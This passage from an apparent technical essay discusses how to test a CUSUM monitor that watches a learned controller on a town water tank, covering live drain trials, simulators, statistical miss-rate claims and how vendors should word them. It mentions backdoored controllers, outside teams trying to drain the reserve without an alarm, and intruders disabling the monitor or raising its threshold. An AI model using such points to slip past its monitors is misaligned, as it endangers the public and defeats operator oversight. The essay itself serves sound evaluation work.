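A plant manager could fairly object that no town would let testers drain its tank 300 times. At one trial each working day, the tests would take more than a year, and some of the faults could injure people or destroy equipment. CISA also advises testing elsewhere first.

Some live tests are easier to run than they sound. Process plants already test their interlocks, sometimes by moving a shut-off valve partway so that production can continue. At the tank, engineers could set the valve to 26% on a quiet night with an operator standing by. The tank would lose 4 cubic metres per step, and the CUSUM monitor should raise an alarm after about 80 minutes, when the tank had lost 64 cubic metres. Opening the valve to 95% would then replace the lost water in 43 minutes. Each trial would take about two hours and leave most of the reserve in the tank,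 and 30 successful nights would support the claim "below 10%" for that drain.

Engineers can confine tests of dangerous faults and adversarial attacks to a simulator or testbed. An outside team can attack a copy of the monitor for months without risk to the plant. Engineers can then try weaker versions of the best attacks on the real equipment, or send falsified readings to the monitor alone. They can use hardware-in-the-loop testing and shadow mode to check for timing problems and false alarms.

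These stages cannot fully replace live trials, because simulation alone cannot establish a low miss rate on a plant. Suppose a monitor catches every fault in 300 simulated trials, and engineers repeat 30 of those trials, chosen at random, on the plant. If it catches all 30 again, the plant results support a miss rate below 10%. The simulated results could lower that limit only if the engineers knew that the simulator and the plant rarely give different results, and 30 matching trials show only that they differ less than 10% of the time. The rover experiment showed that a simulator can differ from real equipment far more often than that. Each failure that engineers find in simulation still saves a live trial.

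Plants can share some of the cost of testing. In type testing, power engineers test one example of a design thoroughly and then give each installed unit a shorter check. A vendor could test a monitor's software in the same way, with the attacks by outside teams as part of the thorough test. Each plant would still need to test its own thresholds and description of normal behaviour, because these come from local data.

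How much testing is reasonable also depends on what the operator plans to change. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, notes that operators are struggling to decide what evidence should allow them to give AI more autonomy. A plant that adds a monitor and keeps its staff, limits and interlocks loses little if the monitor is poor, apart from time spent on false alarms. It could start with a year of replayed logs and a few live faults. A plant that wants to rely on the monitor in place of its night shift needs results for all nine conditions before it removes the shift.

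### Wording the claim

A narrow claim names the plant, the controller, the threshold and the faults. For the tank, it might read:

> On the north tank, with version 3 of the controller and an alarm level of 30, the monitor detected all 30 steady drains of 4 to 7 cubic metres per step, each within two hours. With 95% confidence, it misses fewer than 10% of such drains. It raised four false alarms in twelve months. The level gauge worked correctly throughout. The tests did not include planted behaviour, falsified readings or an adversary.

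To show this, the engineers need to run 30 drains on separate nights, with sizes and dates chosen in advance, and log every trial. They also need twelve months of alarm records with the same threshold and controller version throughout. Four false alarms in a year are consistent with a true rate of up to nine a year, so they should report the count and the period instead of calling false alarms "rare".

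A vendor would probably prefer to say that its monitor "detects harmful behaviour by learned controllers in infrastructure". No set of trials could support that sentence. It covers causes that nobody has thought of and plants unlike any in the tests. A broad claim that tests could support might read:

> In town water systems with separate level and flow gauges, the monitor detects the faults and backdoors listed in the test plan early enough for operators to protect the reserve. With 95% confidence, it meets the plan's targets in more than 90% of such systems. Three outside teams knew its settings but could not alter the level gauges. In three months, none found a way to drain more than half the reserve in one night without triggering an alarm.

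For this claim, the number of plants matters more than the number of trials at each. Success at one plant, even in 300 trials, is compatible with failure at up to 95% of similar plants. The vendor would need to test about 30 water systems, chosen at random from those the claim covers, and find no failures. Each system would have to complete the tests for all nine conditions, though outside teams could attack the shared software just once if the vendor confirmed the main results at each site. If all 30 were volunteers with modern equipment, the claim should be limited to similar systems.

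Neither wording implies that the controller is secure. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) similarly notes that a language model may be good at detecting threats to the grid without the AI agent built around it being secure. An intruder who can switch off the tank's monitor, or change its alarm level from 30 to 3,000, does not need to evade it. Either claim would therefore also need evidence about who can change the monitor's settings and how quickly operators would notice that it had stopped.
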